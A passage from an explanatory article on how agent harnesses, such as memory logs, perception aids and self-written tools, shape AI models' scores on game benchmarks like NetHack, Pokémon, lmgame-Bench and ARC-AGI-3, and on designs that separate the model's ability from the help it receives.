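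The best of five games is usually better than the first even for a player that learns nothing, so only the difference between the two columns is evidence of learning. Some of what the agents learned may also be useless elsewhere. The first level is the same in every attempt, so an agent that finds the stairs in one game can walk straight to them in the next. Deeper levels may differ, because a seed produces the same outcome only if the agent makes the same moves. A test on a new seed after the fifth game would show how much of the improvement came from knowledge of this dungeon and how much came from skill at NetHack.

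Both agents also received reminders written by a person, including that corpses can rot, that prayer has a long cooldown and that the word Elbereth deters many monsters. Models in the original BALROG tests knew these facts but failed to apply them. With the reminders, the agents had less to recall on their own.

GPT-6 Astra's NetHack results are even further apart than Sol's scores on ARC-AGI-3. In BALROG's standard set-up, which provides no tools, its best of five games reached a progression of 20.6%. It won the game with the harness it had written for itself. However, it played an easy character in that game, so the harness may not explain all of the difference.

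### Pokémon and aids to perception

Long before the ARC-AGI-3 dispute, viewers of live-streamed Pokémon games argued about harnesses. In these role-playing games, the player explores towns, caves and buildings, collects creatures and defeats a series of gym leaders. Language models have probably read complete guides to the early games, so they struggle mostly with seeing the screen, finding their way and remembering what they have tried.

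By late 2025, three well-known runs looked like this:

| Model | Game | Model steps | Hours | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Blue | 106,505 | 813 | Finished |
| GPT-5.1 | Crystal | 9,454 | 108 | Finished |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Red | 48,854 | over 300 | Still playing |

Red and Blue are nearly the same game, and Crystal is longer and more complex. Each run in the table had its own harness, so Claude's apparent lag may partly reflect the harness. The developer of Claude's stream deliberately kept the help simple, while the winning harnesses had been refined through long human trial and error and included aids such as a map of explored areas. Each developer had free access to only one company's models, so nobody had run all three with the same harness.

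In the Claude stream, Opus 4.5's progress also depended on its own notes. It could reuse a correct route it had written down, but a false assumption in the notes could cost it days. It spent about 8,000 steps circling one gym in search of an entrance, although the tree it had to cut down was on the screen. A complete log wouldn't have helped it recognize the tree, but might have shown it that it had already walked the same circle many times.

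Even this simple harness changed between runs. Its developer removed some tailored instructions and began to mark certain floor tiles, which send the player spinning across a maze, as obstacles. These labels gave the model some information it would otherwise have had to get from the image, as the object lists did in the Atari experiments, so a better model does not fully explain why Opus 4.5 got further than earlier Claude models. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol had finished Pokémon FireRed by July 2026 with only screen images as input, which suggests that the newest models need less such help.

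lmgame-Bench, which Hu and colleagues released in 2025, makes such aids a controlled part of the test. It runs models on familiar games such as Tetris, Sokoban and Super Mario Bros., and researchers can switch two aids on or off. The perception aid describes the screen in text, for example by listing where each box stands. The memory aid keeps recent moves and the model's reflections on them. If a model improves with the perception aid, poor vision was holding it back, and if it improves only with the memory aid, the trouble was more likely keeping track of the game. A single score for the Pokémon runs can't distinguish the two.

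### Separating the model from the help

The most direct design is a crossed comparison, in which researchers run every model with every harness. ARC Prize's two columns are a small example, and comparing them shows that the harness changes the order of the models. A useful crossed comparison also includes a version of the harness with the same tools and instructions but without the feature being tested, as in the PRO-LONG study. If a new harness adds a log, code tools and advice all at once, it is hard to tell from its score which of them helped.

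Held-out games test whether a harness helps only in the games its designers know. This works best if the designers finish the harness before anyone runs it on the held-out games. In the 2026 Kaggle competition on ARC-AGI-3, entrants submitted complete agents that had to play hidden games without internet access. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won with 72.56%. According to ARC Prize, an earlier Tufa Labs entry, which won the first milestone prize in the summer, was a small open-source model that played by writing and running Python.

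*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, which scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard. It tests guesses about the rules with short runs of actions and keeps confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in files, much like the self-written memory in other harnesses. Frieder credits the result to many design and training choices together. One submission also used a version of the model further trained with reinforcement learning.

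These scores are good evidence that a harness can carry over to unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 games, which the foundation doubted in March. But the entrants knew the ARC-AGI-3 format and built their agents for it, so the scores are not evidence that a harness would carry over to NetHack. A stricter test would run an agent built for ARC-AGI-3, unchanged, on a different kind of game. PRO-LONG comes close, since the same log and tools helped in both kinds of game, though Fox and colleagues wrote separate instructions for each.

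Labelled tracks keep readers from comparing scores from different conditions. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* separates Standard, Provider Adapter and Kaggle results, and self-reported harnesses from outside developers have their own page. A label is most useful if it also states the conditions that changed scores in the cases above: which games, how many moves, how many attempts, whether the score is an average or a best result, and what the instructions say. The version of the scoring rules also matters. Arcgentica, a harness for Opus 4.6, went from 36.1% to 39.0% on the same recorded games when Fox and colleagues applied the newer rules.

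Comparisons between models and people also need to account for the tools each can use. ARC Prize notes that its human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad. When ARC Prize ran Astra with PRO-LONG, the model built a small software library for a maze game, with separate programs for finding routes, fighting guards and predicting patrols. A person with only a screen and arrow keys can't do that. Researchers could give people paper and a programming tool, or compare people only with models that have neither. Epoch AI gave people and models matching interfaces for Earthborne Rangers, and Yi and colleagues did so for Minecraft.
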